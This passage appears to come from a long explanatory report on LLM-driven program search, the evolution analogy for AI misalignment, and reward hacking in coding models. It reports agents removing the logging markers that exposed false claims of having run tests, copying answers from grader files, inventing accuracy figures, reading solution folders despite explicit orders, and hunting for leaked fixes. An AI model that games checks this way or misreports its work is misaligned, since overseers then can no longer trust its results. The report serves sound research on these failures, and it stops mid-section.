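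After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents also did better with other language models, so the gain did not depend entirely on the model used in the search. Their performance was close to that of the best human-designed open-source agents.

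One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The next table compares that run with other searches, using Smith's figures for a FunSearch run on a different mathematical problem.

| Search | Variants written | Cost | Cost per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, one problem | 2,000,000 | $800 to $1,400 | less than $0.001 |
| Quantum codes, five campaigns | 1,651 | $237 | $0.14 |
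| Automatic kernel agent | 133 | $660 | $5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | about $22,000 | about $275 |

These figures don't all include the same costs. The quantum-code figure, for example, includes only model fees and leaves out control experiments and failed runs. But the range is far too wide to be explained by such differences. A computer can score a short mathematical function in seconds, while scoring a coding agent means running a language model through dozens of programming tasks. A search that writes more capable programs can therefore test far fewer of them on the same budget.

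The developers also tried to use the system to stop agents from sometimes claiming to have run tests when they hadn't. The score relied on markers in the agent's records that showed when it had used a tool. One new agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check could no longer detect false claims. The instructions had told the agent not to do this, and the developers had hidden the checking code from it. They found the problem because they kept a record of every change.

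### Gains that disappeared on held-out data

A program can also exploit a test that has no obvious bug. Smith's agents worked with 15 artificial test cases, and some programs scored nearly perfectly on them. On the real DNA of 53 proteins, the evolutionary systems' top programs from the end of each run scored only 0.58 to 0.60 or returned no pattern. Programs from the middle of the same runs scored about 0.85.

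The decline is visible within a single run of one of Smith's own agents. As its test score rose, its score on real DNA went from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. The test was a useful proxy at first, but further progress on it made performance on real DNA worse. The extremal form of Goodhart's law describes this pattern.

Choosing programs by test score also made the result worse, even without repeated editing. Among the single attempts with one of the prompts, the program with the highest test score did badly on real data, so the more attempts Smith chose from, the more likely he was to pick that program.

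A formula that Nguyen and colleagues use shows how many test cases can prevent this. It limits how much worse the selected program can be, on average, than the best one available. In the simplest case, where *N* programs were written without feedback from the test and errors range from 0 to 1, it becomes

expected loss from picking the wrong program ≤ √(ln *N* / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of test cases. Picking from 15 programs with 15 test cases gives a limit of 0.30, which is almost no protection. With 1,500 test cases the limit is 0.03, and even with two million programs to pick from it is only 0.07. More test cases therefore help much more than fewer candidates.

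The formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the program will face in use. Smith's artificial cases were not a random sample, so adding more of them would not have provided this guarantee. The formula also assumes that the test results did not influence the programs, but an evolutionary loop uses those results at every step. Nguyen and colleagues expect written principles to overfit less than code, because a short principle can store less information about particular test cases.

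### What selection, the model and the evaluator contributed

On Smith's artificial test, a single attempt by the model scored about 0.78, and the best of 15 attempts scored 0.846. The minimal loop, which let the model build on its last attempt, reached 0.891. Selection and repeated improvement therefore added about 0.11 to the score of a single attempt. On real DNA, however, the loop's best program was no better than the best single attempt. Most of what carried over was knowledge the model already had, and selection found the attempts that used it well.

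Selection matters more when a model rarely produces a good answer in one attempt. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and tested the resulting versions on matrix multiplication and one other problem. AlphaEvolve did worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, when the prompt contained less information, and when it used only a small language model. Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine improved less without its archive. Both selection and the model's knowledge therefore contributed to these systems' results.

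The researchers supplied some of what the model appeared to contribute. In the first three quantum-code campaigns, every code with a distance of 6 or more used a pattern that they had already written into the starting program. The search did find new examples of the pattern, including a good one with 288 physical qubits.

Whether any of this effort was useful depended on the evaluator. Smith's first search ran for 13 days and 1,588 agent sessions on an artificial test that did not track real performance well, and it stalled. He then switched to real DNA, restored feedback that a fault had been deleting, and rewrote the instructions. The next 11 experiments raised the score from 0.312 to 0.709. Because he changed several things at once, the gain can't all be attributed to the better test. But of the 229 million tokens he used on the project, he attributes 131 million to finding out what the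 system around the model was missing.

Designing the tests took much less work for AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, because their definitions already specify exactly what counts as a solution. For a GPU kernel, people have to decide which inputs to test, how to measure time and how to tell a correct answer from a copied one. Oliaro and colleagues learned to require a minimum speed in every configuration, because an agent could otherwise reach the target average by improving only the easy ones. They also stopped letting a language model judge whether the agent had finished, after it accepted a claim of success that a person later found to be false.

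## Human motives: what natural selection rewarded and what people want

Natural selection favoured the genes of people who left the most descendants, yet few people try to leave as many descendants as they can. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat this as a warning about AI, arguing that training a system towards a target doesn't reliably make the system want it. Their critics accept many of the facts about people but doubt that training an AI resembles evolution closely enough for the lesson to apply.

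### The argument from inclusive fitness

*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring and those of relatives. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. If you carry a rare gene, each of your full siblings has about a one in two chance of carrying it too. So a gene that leads people to have one fewer child in order to help a sibling raise three more tends to spread.

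The argument has four steps:

1. Over hundreds of millions of years, selection favoured whatever genes raised fitness at the time.
2. The people who resulted want many things, such as good food, sex, friendship and beauty, and hardly anyone wants fitness for its own sake.
3. Once people had the technology, they found ways to get what they wanted with no gain in fitness, such as contraception and sweeteners without calories.
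4. An AI may likewise come to want things that merely went along with its target in training, and pursue them in other ways when it has new options.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain the second step. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. An urge to hide nuts requires no understanding, and squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have planned for one, so selection spread the urge. The urge works crudely, since squirrels in several studies failed to recover 70% or more of their nuts. Selection produced the urge first for much the same reason that Sims's virtual creatures fell over instead of walking.

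Human tastes have a similar history. The anthropology magazine Sapiens reports that newborns like sweetness and reject bitterness without being taught. When sugar was scarce, a liking for it led people to nourishing food, and genes could produce that liking far more easily than a concept of nutrition. Today the sweetest foods are often unhealthy, but people still like them.

In 2022, Soares proposed a test of what people want. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served your survival and reproduction equally well. Or suppose they offered to kill you and use your atoms to build something that would spread your genes as widely as possible. A being that wanted only fitness would gladly accept the second offer, but most people would find it horrifying.

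Soares distinguished two claims. The first, which he hoped nobody would dispute, is that people don't maximise fitness. The second, which he considered more controversial, is that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. Much of the debate concerns the second claim, although many of the objections are about the first.

### Executing adaptations and maximising fitness

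By the early 1990s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had argued that people execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An *adaptation* is a trait, such as hunger or sexual jealousy, that spread because it raised fitness in past environments. Executing it means acting on it whether or not it still raises fitness.

The two kinds of creature may behave identically in the environment where an adaptation evolved, but they differ when the behaviour no longer has the result it had there.

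| New option | A fitness maximiser | Someone executing adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetener without calories | ignores it unless it improves health or fertility | enjoys the taste |
| Contraception | uses it only when a delay leads to more descendants | uses it to have sex without having children |
| Sperm bank | donates as often as possible | usually never considers it |

Sperm donation is the most striking case. Some donors have fathered hundreds of children, so a man with two could multiply that number a hundredfold with little effort, yet hardly any man tries.

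Ignorance of genetics explains only part of this. People have always understood what grandchildren are, and a single overriding desire for grandchildren would have tracked fitness better than a mixture of desires for comfort, status, sex and company. Selection never produced such a desire, possibly because planning for grandchildren takes long chains of reasoning, in which early humans would often have made mistakes. Ready-made desires for food and safety were more reliable.

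This looks like what is called goal misgeneralisation in machines, as in the mail robot that kept delivering to the end of the corridor.

### How far and how fast behaviour has changed

Yudkowsky holds that the link between desires and fitness survived the introduction of farming and broke only with recent technology, including contraception. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, disputes this. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, often by infanticide or neglect. Sotala cites anthropologists who found that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers, who had to carry small children from camp to camp, generally wanted fewer children than farmers, who could put theirs to work.

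Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If he is right, low birth rates are how people have long responded to similar conditions. Most people also still want children. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them.

However, infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception. It comes after a pregnancy, which is dangerous and takes a lot of energy, and most societies have had taboos against it. Forager birth rates also can't have stayed as low, relative to deaths, as those of many rich countries today. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay the same size. At 1.5, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, so after ten generations only about 3% of the population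 is left. Sotala is right that the desires are old, but their effect on the number of descendants has changed a lot.

The change has also been fast. Modern contraception spread within two or three generations, while a new mutation with a 3% advantage takes tens of thousands of years to appear and spread. Selection can act faster on differences that already exist. Suppose 1% of people inherit a strong desire for children, have 50% more children than everyone else, and pass the desire on to all of them. People with this desire would make up half the population after about 11 generations, or 280 years.

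The present gap may therefore be temporary. But technology changes a lot in 280 years, and people may invent several more ways to separate their desires from reproduction before selection adjusts to the latest one.

### Whether fitness was a target at all

Sotala's main objection is to the premise that evolution optimised people for fitness. He asks us to imagine a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 of them. One gene with two versions, light and dark, controls their colour. Of the 200 copies of the gene in the population, 120 are light and 80 are dark. The breeder chooses all the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation gets

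light version: 5,400 copies from 120, a fitness of 45

dark version: 2,600 copies from 80, a fitness of 32.5

The breeder selected for paleness, and the two fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured one version of the gene over the other. Sotala argues that natural selection works the same way, with birds and weather in place of the breeder. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading. It compares four definitions of fitness, argues that each measures the intensity of selection, and concludes that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

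The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Dark moths did better in England's sooty cities, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a poison and its antidote, which helps while their neighbours have no antidote. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it take over. The antidote then becomes useless too and disappears, which leaves the population vulnerable to the next strain that makes a poison.

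Selection can even lower average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water. When every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit.

Sotala infers that we should compare what people want with the particular traits that selection favoured. By that measure people have changed little, since they still care about sex, children, status and stories. Developers can also keep their target constant, which evolution never did, so he expects a trained AI to keep its goal at least as well as people have kept theirs.

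A reader of Sotala's post replied that moth colours don't change at random. The breeder's preference for paleness comes first and determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour helps a moth survive, and the moths' colour changes accordingly. Survival and reproduction can then reasonably count as the criterion, even though the favoured colour varies. A program that learns to play Go against improving opponents also needs different tactics at different stages, but the criterion remains winning.

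The reader also pointed out that the warning about AI requires only a desire that spread because of its effects and persists when those effects stop, not a single fixed target. Sotala agrees with this weaker version but rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable.

They disagreed about abstract desires in particular. Blinking is a fixed behaviour, but curiosity can lead someone to taste a plant, study mathematics or launch a rocket. For most of history nobody could have eradicated a disease, but people with an ordinary fear of death and concern for others eventually wiped out smallpox, which was unlike anything their ancestors had done. Sotala answers that those ancestors would have understood the motive and probably cheered. He thinks we would generally be pleased if an AI's goals extended to new situations in that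 way.

The smallpox example supports Sotala's argument only if the observer shares the motive. Ancient people would have approved because they also hated disease. But an AI might learn to care about something that merely accompanied good behaviour in training. Its later actions could then follow just as naturally from its original motive and still alarm its developers.

### Whether humans are a success by evolution's own measure

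In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares. He measures success by how many copies of a species' genes exist, and by his count humans exceed a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich report that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of total mammal weight.

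Cannell argues that if intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproduction, we might find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out that way, but there are none. He also argues that it makes no difference whether people consciously pursue fitness. Selection produced several overlapping desires, and any one of them can fail in many individuals without much effect on the species.

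One critic replied that selection increases the share of the population that carries the more successful genes, not the total number of genes. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than their neighbours but harms everyone as it spreads, for example by making them fight over food. The population grows by 10% per generation if nobody carries the gene and shrinks by 16% if everybody does. Carriers still have more offspring than non-carriers at every point in between, so the gene spreads even if the species then dies out. Population size is therefore a poor measure of what selection favours.

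Cannell answered that groups and species compete too, so the most destructive genes tend to disappear along with the populations that carry them. He also thinks humans would score well on any sensible measure. His critic accused him of looking at the outcome and then declaring it the target.

The absence of a collapse so far is weak evidence that a mismatch between desires and fitness is harmless, because we know of only one species that has reached this stage, and it has had effective contraception for only a few generations. Most human population growth came from farming, sanitation and medicine, which gave people food and healthy children. People wanted these anyway, and they also raised fitness. Growth slowed when people gained ways to get what they wanted without raising their fitness. Human population history therefore shows that such a mismatch can do little harm for a long time, but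 it does not show how people would behave with much greater power to satisfy their desires.

Cannell accepts a limit of this kind. In a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he considers a single medieval person who takes over the world by magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and he agrees that the corresponding risk from one dominant AI would be high. He expects many AI systems to share power instead, so that their differing goals average out and leave their common concern for people. Averaging would work if the systems' errors were independent, but systems trained on similar data with similar methods may share errors, which averaging would preserve.

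### Evolution as the designer of a learning process

The *sharp left turn* is Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that something like this happened to humans for reasons that don't apply to AI.

In Pope's account, human development involves two processes, one inside the other. Genes determine how the brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding. The brain learns for a lifetime, while selection acts on the genes only once per generation. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most animals, nearly all of that learning disappears at death. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, he calculates, culture accumulates knowledge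 about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

To repeat this, an AI developer would have to do three things:

- build a learner whose own rewards make no mention of human values
- give that learner billions of times as much optimisation as the process that designed it
- let it run without supervision

Pope considers this absurd even for a developer who cares only about performance. Developers put most of their computation into training one large network directly and comparatively little into searching for better ways to train it.

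Pope applies the same reasoning to motives. Each person learns from birth in the surroundings of their own time, rather than growing up on the savannah and then moving to a city. He therefore counts ancestral and modern people as separate training runs, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to a single AI, first in training and then in use. One would expect different surroundings to produce different adults.

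In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also responds to Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. He argues that selection couldn't discourage a craving for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas AI developers can penalise behaviour they don't want as soon as they see it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope explains one episode in human history and then dismisses every comparison with evolution. Few historical comparisons would meet that standard, since the exact mechanism almost never recurs. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of the episode. Young chimpanzees, for instance, learn to use tools by watching adults, so genes are not the only way animals pass on what they know.

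Pope's point about separate training runs holds for individual people, but the brain's reward system did carry over into new surroundings. Selection shaped it on the savannah, and people are born with much the same system today. Developers who use reinforcement learning play a similar role to selection when they choose the rewards and leave the resulting motives to the learning process. Pope recommends human learning within a lifetime as a better comparison for AI, but that isn't entirely reassuring either, because two children with the same upbringing can grow up to want very different things.

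His argument is strongest against the idea that abilities must jump suddenly. He accepts that AI could still advance very fast if AI systems did the research, and he expects existing safety methods to mostly keep working during such a period. He bases that expectation on experience with AI systems and no longer on evolution.

### Selective breeding as a closer comparison

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for AI training and preferred the analogy of animal breeding, in which a breeder sees how the offspring behave and changes course if necessary. He thought people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have both traits across the present range of human ability. If the friendliest and most intelligent of them continued the programme carefully, he thought it might not fail until far beyond that range.

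Dogs, the usual example, descend from wolves, and after thousands of years of breeding most are safe around children. The breeds that attack people most readily are largely those that people bred for aggression. People judge a sheepdog by whether it does what the breeder wanted, not by whether it maximises its number of puppies.

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that breeders control only the traits they pay attention to. People bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, and the dogs have trouble breathing. Natural selection shows the same pattern in tigers. Their orange coats are conspicuous to humans, but deer can't easily distinguish orange from green. The coat only had to hide the tiger from its prey, so how it looked to other animals hardly affected selection. Breeders also start with an animal they know well and change it a little at a time, while a neural network could in principle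 settle on a far wider range of behaviour.

One answer is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, rather than picking at random from all the networks that fit the training data. It can also learn from billions of examples of the behaviour people want. Training on text produces fluent language models, whereas no one could breed a dog to speak English. Strange results are therefore less likely than a count of all possible networks would suggest. They are still possible, because the simplest solution that fits the training data may differ from the one the developer intended.

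The comparison also depends on whether mistakes appear early enough to correct. In a discussion of *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate, one commenter argued that developers gain experience with each generation of models and can add whatever it lacked before building the next. Someone replied that this amounts to predicting that no sharp left turn will ever happen because none has happened yet. That is a little unfair, since the commenter also argued that abilities tend to grow smoothly. But smooth growth helps developers only if each generation reveals the faults that would matter later.

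Rare faults are easy to miss even when testing can reveal them. If a system behaves badly in one situation out of 100,000, a test of 100,000 random situations has a 63% chance of including at least one failure. If the system would behave badly only when nobody could stop it, ordinary tests may never include that situation.

### Which differences matter for AI

People don't maximise their genetic fitness, although their numbers have grown enormously, and their surroundings changed faster than their genes could adapt. These facts alone don't show whether AI will repeat the pattern, which depends on how closely its training matches the process that produced human motives.

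| Difference | Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What the process sets directly | about 3 billion letters of DNA, which guide the growth of a brain with roughly 100 trillion connections | every weight in the network |
| Feedback during a lifetime | from rewards fixed by the genes; selection acts only through survival and reproduction | corrections throughout training, with rewards that developers can change |
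| Inspection and correction | none | developers test behaviour, partly examine the network's workings and retrain it |
| Later surroundings | contraception, sweeteners and other things absent from the past | some situations that developers can rehearse and some that they can't foresee or stage |

The first three differences support the critics. Genes can't specify each connection in a brain, so they could hardly have installed a concept as abstract as fitness. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that store a network's concepts. A language model can already explain what fitness is and describe human values in detail, but no brain had the concept of fitness while selection was shaping the basic human drives.

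Having a concept is different from being motivated by it. A biologist who understands fitness may decide not to have children. Developers still have to connect the right concept to the system's behaviour, and their examples may not distinguish it from a similar one. Yudkowsky and Soares give the case of a chatbot that learns from users' ratings. "Do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" both fit the data whenever users judge correctly, so more feedback of the same kind strengthens both. To separate them, developers need cases in which users approve of advice that the developers know is bad.

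Direct control over every weight is therefore most useful against errors that show up in the score. Developers have a large advantage over evolution in surroundings they can anticipate and test. The advantage is smaller in surroundings where a system has options that nobody can safely give it in a test, which are the ones that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue on this argument, observes that parental love and fitness diverged further as industrial society gave parents more ways to help their children. Critics can reply that the love itself lasted. If an AI had a comparable concern for people, it wouldn't matter much that its training no longer controlled the consequences.

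Together, these differences make evolution a weaker basis for predicting how badly AI training will go, though it is still relevant. The human case shows that a search can produce capable minds that don't want what the search rewarded. But we can't use it to estimate how often a process with different tools would fail, and one species would be too small a sample anyway.

### Whether competition would make AI selfish

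Yudkowsky and Soares worry that training may fail to instil its target. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also argued from evolution, but he worries that competition will select for selfish traits, such as a drive for self-preservation and power, even if no developer aims for them.

Boudry and Friederich set out his case using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and those traits must affect how well they survive and reproduce. AI systems arguably meet all three. Companies offer different models, each model influences its successors, and customers abandon the ones that do badly.

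Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet these minimal conditions without resembling evolution in the wild. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. The more intelligent agents direct variation and selection towards their own ends, the less reason there is to expect the traits typical of wild animals. They compare present AI development to domestication. A farmer's cattle compete to be chosen for breeding, but the farmer may choose the docile ones. Likewise, a model that obeys its users may outsell one that resists them.

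They accept that Hendrycks's conclusion would hold under different conditions. If an AI went feral, copying itself and competing for computers without human supervision, selection would favor whatever traits helped it spread. Domestication would then offer no protection, because humans would no longer be choosing which traits to keep.

The protection may also weaken while people are still choosing, if they can't judge what they are choosing. Suppose a system's apparent usefulness is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at deceiving people. If the two vary independently and are equally heritable, but deceptive skill has four times the variance, choosing the systems that seem most useful raises deceptive skill four times as fast as real usefulness. Objective tests would help if the systems can't exploit them as easily as they can fool people.

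Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about what competition favours among systems that people build, sell and replace. Their argument becomes weaker as AI systems take over designing and choosing their successors.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence from people will take several generations to become clear, which is too slow to help AI developers. Sotala's view would gain support if birth rates rose again once raising children became easier, because that would suggest the old balance of desires still influenced behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares's reading would gain support if each new source of pleasure or status reduced births further, even among people who could easily afford children.

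Trained AI systems can provide faster and more direct evidence. These results would favour Yudkowsky and Soares:

- Systems with equally good scores in training pursue clearly different ends when they get new options.
- Penalties remove a fault in the tested situations and leave it in similar ones that nobody tested.
- The gap between intended and actual behaviour grows as systems become more capable.

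These would favour their critics:

- Developers correctly predict how a system will behave in kinds of situations that they kept out of its training.
- A correction made in one setting carries over to very different ones.
- Examination of a network's workings reveals an unwanted motive before it affects behaviour, and retraining removes the motive itself.

The hardest case to test is a system that has gained enough power to ignore its developers. A realistic test would have to give the system that power, and a simulated test works only if the system can't tell it is in a simulation. Even Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested.

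## Language models trained against automatic tests

Coding models that developers train by reinforcement learning on automatic tests already provide some of the evidence that human history can't.

### How a passed test changes the model

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build the tasks. They take a public software project with a bug that somebody has since fixed, and reset the files to their state before the fix. The model gets these files and a description of the bug, but not the *hidden tests*, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. With a method such as GRPO, the model attempts the task several times, reading files, running commands and editing the code. A program runs the hidden tests on each result and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat actions from attempts that scored above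 the task's average, and less likely to repeat those from attempts that scored below it.

Nobody has to read the attempts or describe a good repair, so developers can run this on a huge number of tasks. But the score treats all passing attempts alike. Suppose a model repairs a bug honestly in 10% of attempts, exploits the test in 2% and fails in the rest. If training multiplies the probability of both passing approaches by the same factor, their ratio stays at five to one, and once the failures have disappeared, the model repairs the bug in 83% of attempts and exploits the test in 17%. On a harder task, where honest repairs succeed in only 0.1% of attempts, the same 2% of exploits would grow to 95%. Real training is messier, partly because changing the weights for one task affects all the others.

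Developers have a good reason to choose hard tasks. If a model always passes or always fails a task, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. Gui therefore looked for tasks with widely varying scores, which lie at the limit of a model's ability. Exploits are also more likely to outnumber legitimate solutions on these tasks than on easy ones.

### Wrong repairs that earned a reward

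*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept a wrong repair. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench bugs. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the original human repair on extra inputs and compared the results.

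Claude Sonnet 4, as the attacker, wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the human repair on 22% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 58% over three runs with the same tests, so a test that is good enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. However, many of the differences may not matter, because only 22% of tasks had a Sonnet 5.5 patch that went wrong on an input mentioned in the bug report.

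Tests also often lead to the right answer. When Rajan hid the human repair from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the model's supposed exploits turned out to be that same repair. When a bug is small, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

Rajan also checked what tests had rewarded in practice. The developers of an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had trained it to imitate attempts that passed the tests. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the tests still select what the model learns from. Of 873 such attempts, 169 gave a different result from the reference repair on a case in the bug report. A language model judged 60 of these, or 6.9% of the total, to be wrong repairs. One of the 60 recognised the random numbers that the test used and returned stored answers. Other model reviews put the share of wrong repairs between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the verdicts. If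 the verdicts are roughly right, about one example in fifteen taught the model something its developers didn't want.

A test can also reject correct answers. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a mathematical problem with infinitely many solutions, but its test accepts only one, a pair of numbers that includes 20250126. Almost no program that actually solves the problem would produce that pair, so training on this task could reward almost only exploits. In the paper's experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, could read most of the test cases. It wrote expected answers straight into its program on 4 of 9 problems with this kind of fault, but on only 1 of 145 clear problems. Such faults are common. Rajan reports that OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that the tests for at least 59% of them reject correct solutions.

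Good tests take a lot of work. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests for 100 tasks in the revised version, and succeeded on 23. Language models can write extra tests much faster, but in Rajan's audit 62% of those tests also rejected the correct repair.

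### Exploit rates in thirteen models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often finished models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and date from 2025 or earlier. Their tasks included searching logs and speeding up a program. The workspace was laid out like those of common benchmarks, where a model can often reach files that belong to the test. The instructions didn't mention cheating. A program checked the record of every command and file access for six kinds of exploit.

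In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight steps. It noticed an index that belonged to the grading program and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that nothing would load the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

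Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks. The shortcuts stayed the same, but a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of results that involved an exploit.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
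| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be convincing on their own, but the overall pattern is clear.

The two DeepSeek models are the best evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. They share a structure and the same general training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman doesn't attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on those examples. The Claude 4.5 models had the lowest rates even though their training also included reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce frequent exploits, at least on tasks like these.

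### Why one rate does not predict another

A model with a low exploit rate on one kind of task can have a high rate on another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and automatically recorded whether a model used them. In single-player games, the model could open a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The table shows five of the 12 models they tested.

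| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Altered opponent's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never stole solutions and Grok 4.1 Fast did so more than any other model in the group, yet they exploited the planted bug at almost the same rate. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the first two columns is about 0.01, so a model's rate of one exploit is practically no help in predicting its rate of the other. Each model had only about 25 chances to exploit a bug, so chance may hide a weak correlation, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

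In a separate experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the loophole, but after using it once they nearly always used it again. Their weights didn't change between games, so training can't explain the repetition.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) then applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded whether the model opened them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 34.5% of tasks. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit order not to read the folder reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files on 47.7% of tasks without either instruction, 59.8% after the general request and 16.3% after the explicit order.

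The rates without instruction are hard to interpret. A notice in the folder said the files were for checking the tasks but didn't forbid reading them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a test file in one task, told the user in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it. Gemini's rate after the explicit order is much clearer evidence of misbehaviour.

The same team ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by exploiting the tests, the models did so on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they exploited the tests on at most 2% of tasks. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the terminal tasks and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the test.

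### Searching for an answer that wasn't there

Projects often keep their full history, so a careless developer may leave the real repair in the files. Gui removed that history, disconnected the network and gave eight models three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, including Linux.

Nearly all the models looked for the finished repair anyway. They usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck, first in the project's history and later across the rest of the computer. The models made no such searches on two of the 20 tasks, both among the easier ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately for comparison, was flagged only once, for looking through the installed software on a task where an honest programmer would probably have done the same.

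Gui's categories probably include some other innocent behaviour. For example, a model that listed the computer's installed libraries fell into the most serious category, though programmers do this all the time. Searching through discarded versions of a project is harder to excuse. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the files.

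Gui believes that these models learned to look for leaked answers because their training tasks contained some. That would explain why they kept looking in a place where they couldn't find any. But the study compares finished models, so it can't confirm what happened in their training.

### One model with three time horizons

Exploits can also make it impossible to measure how capable a model is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

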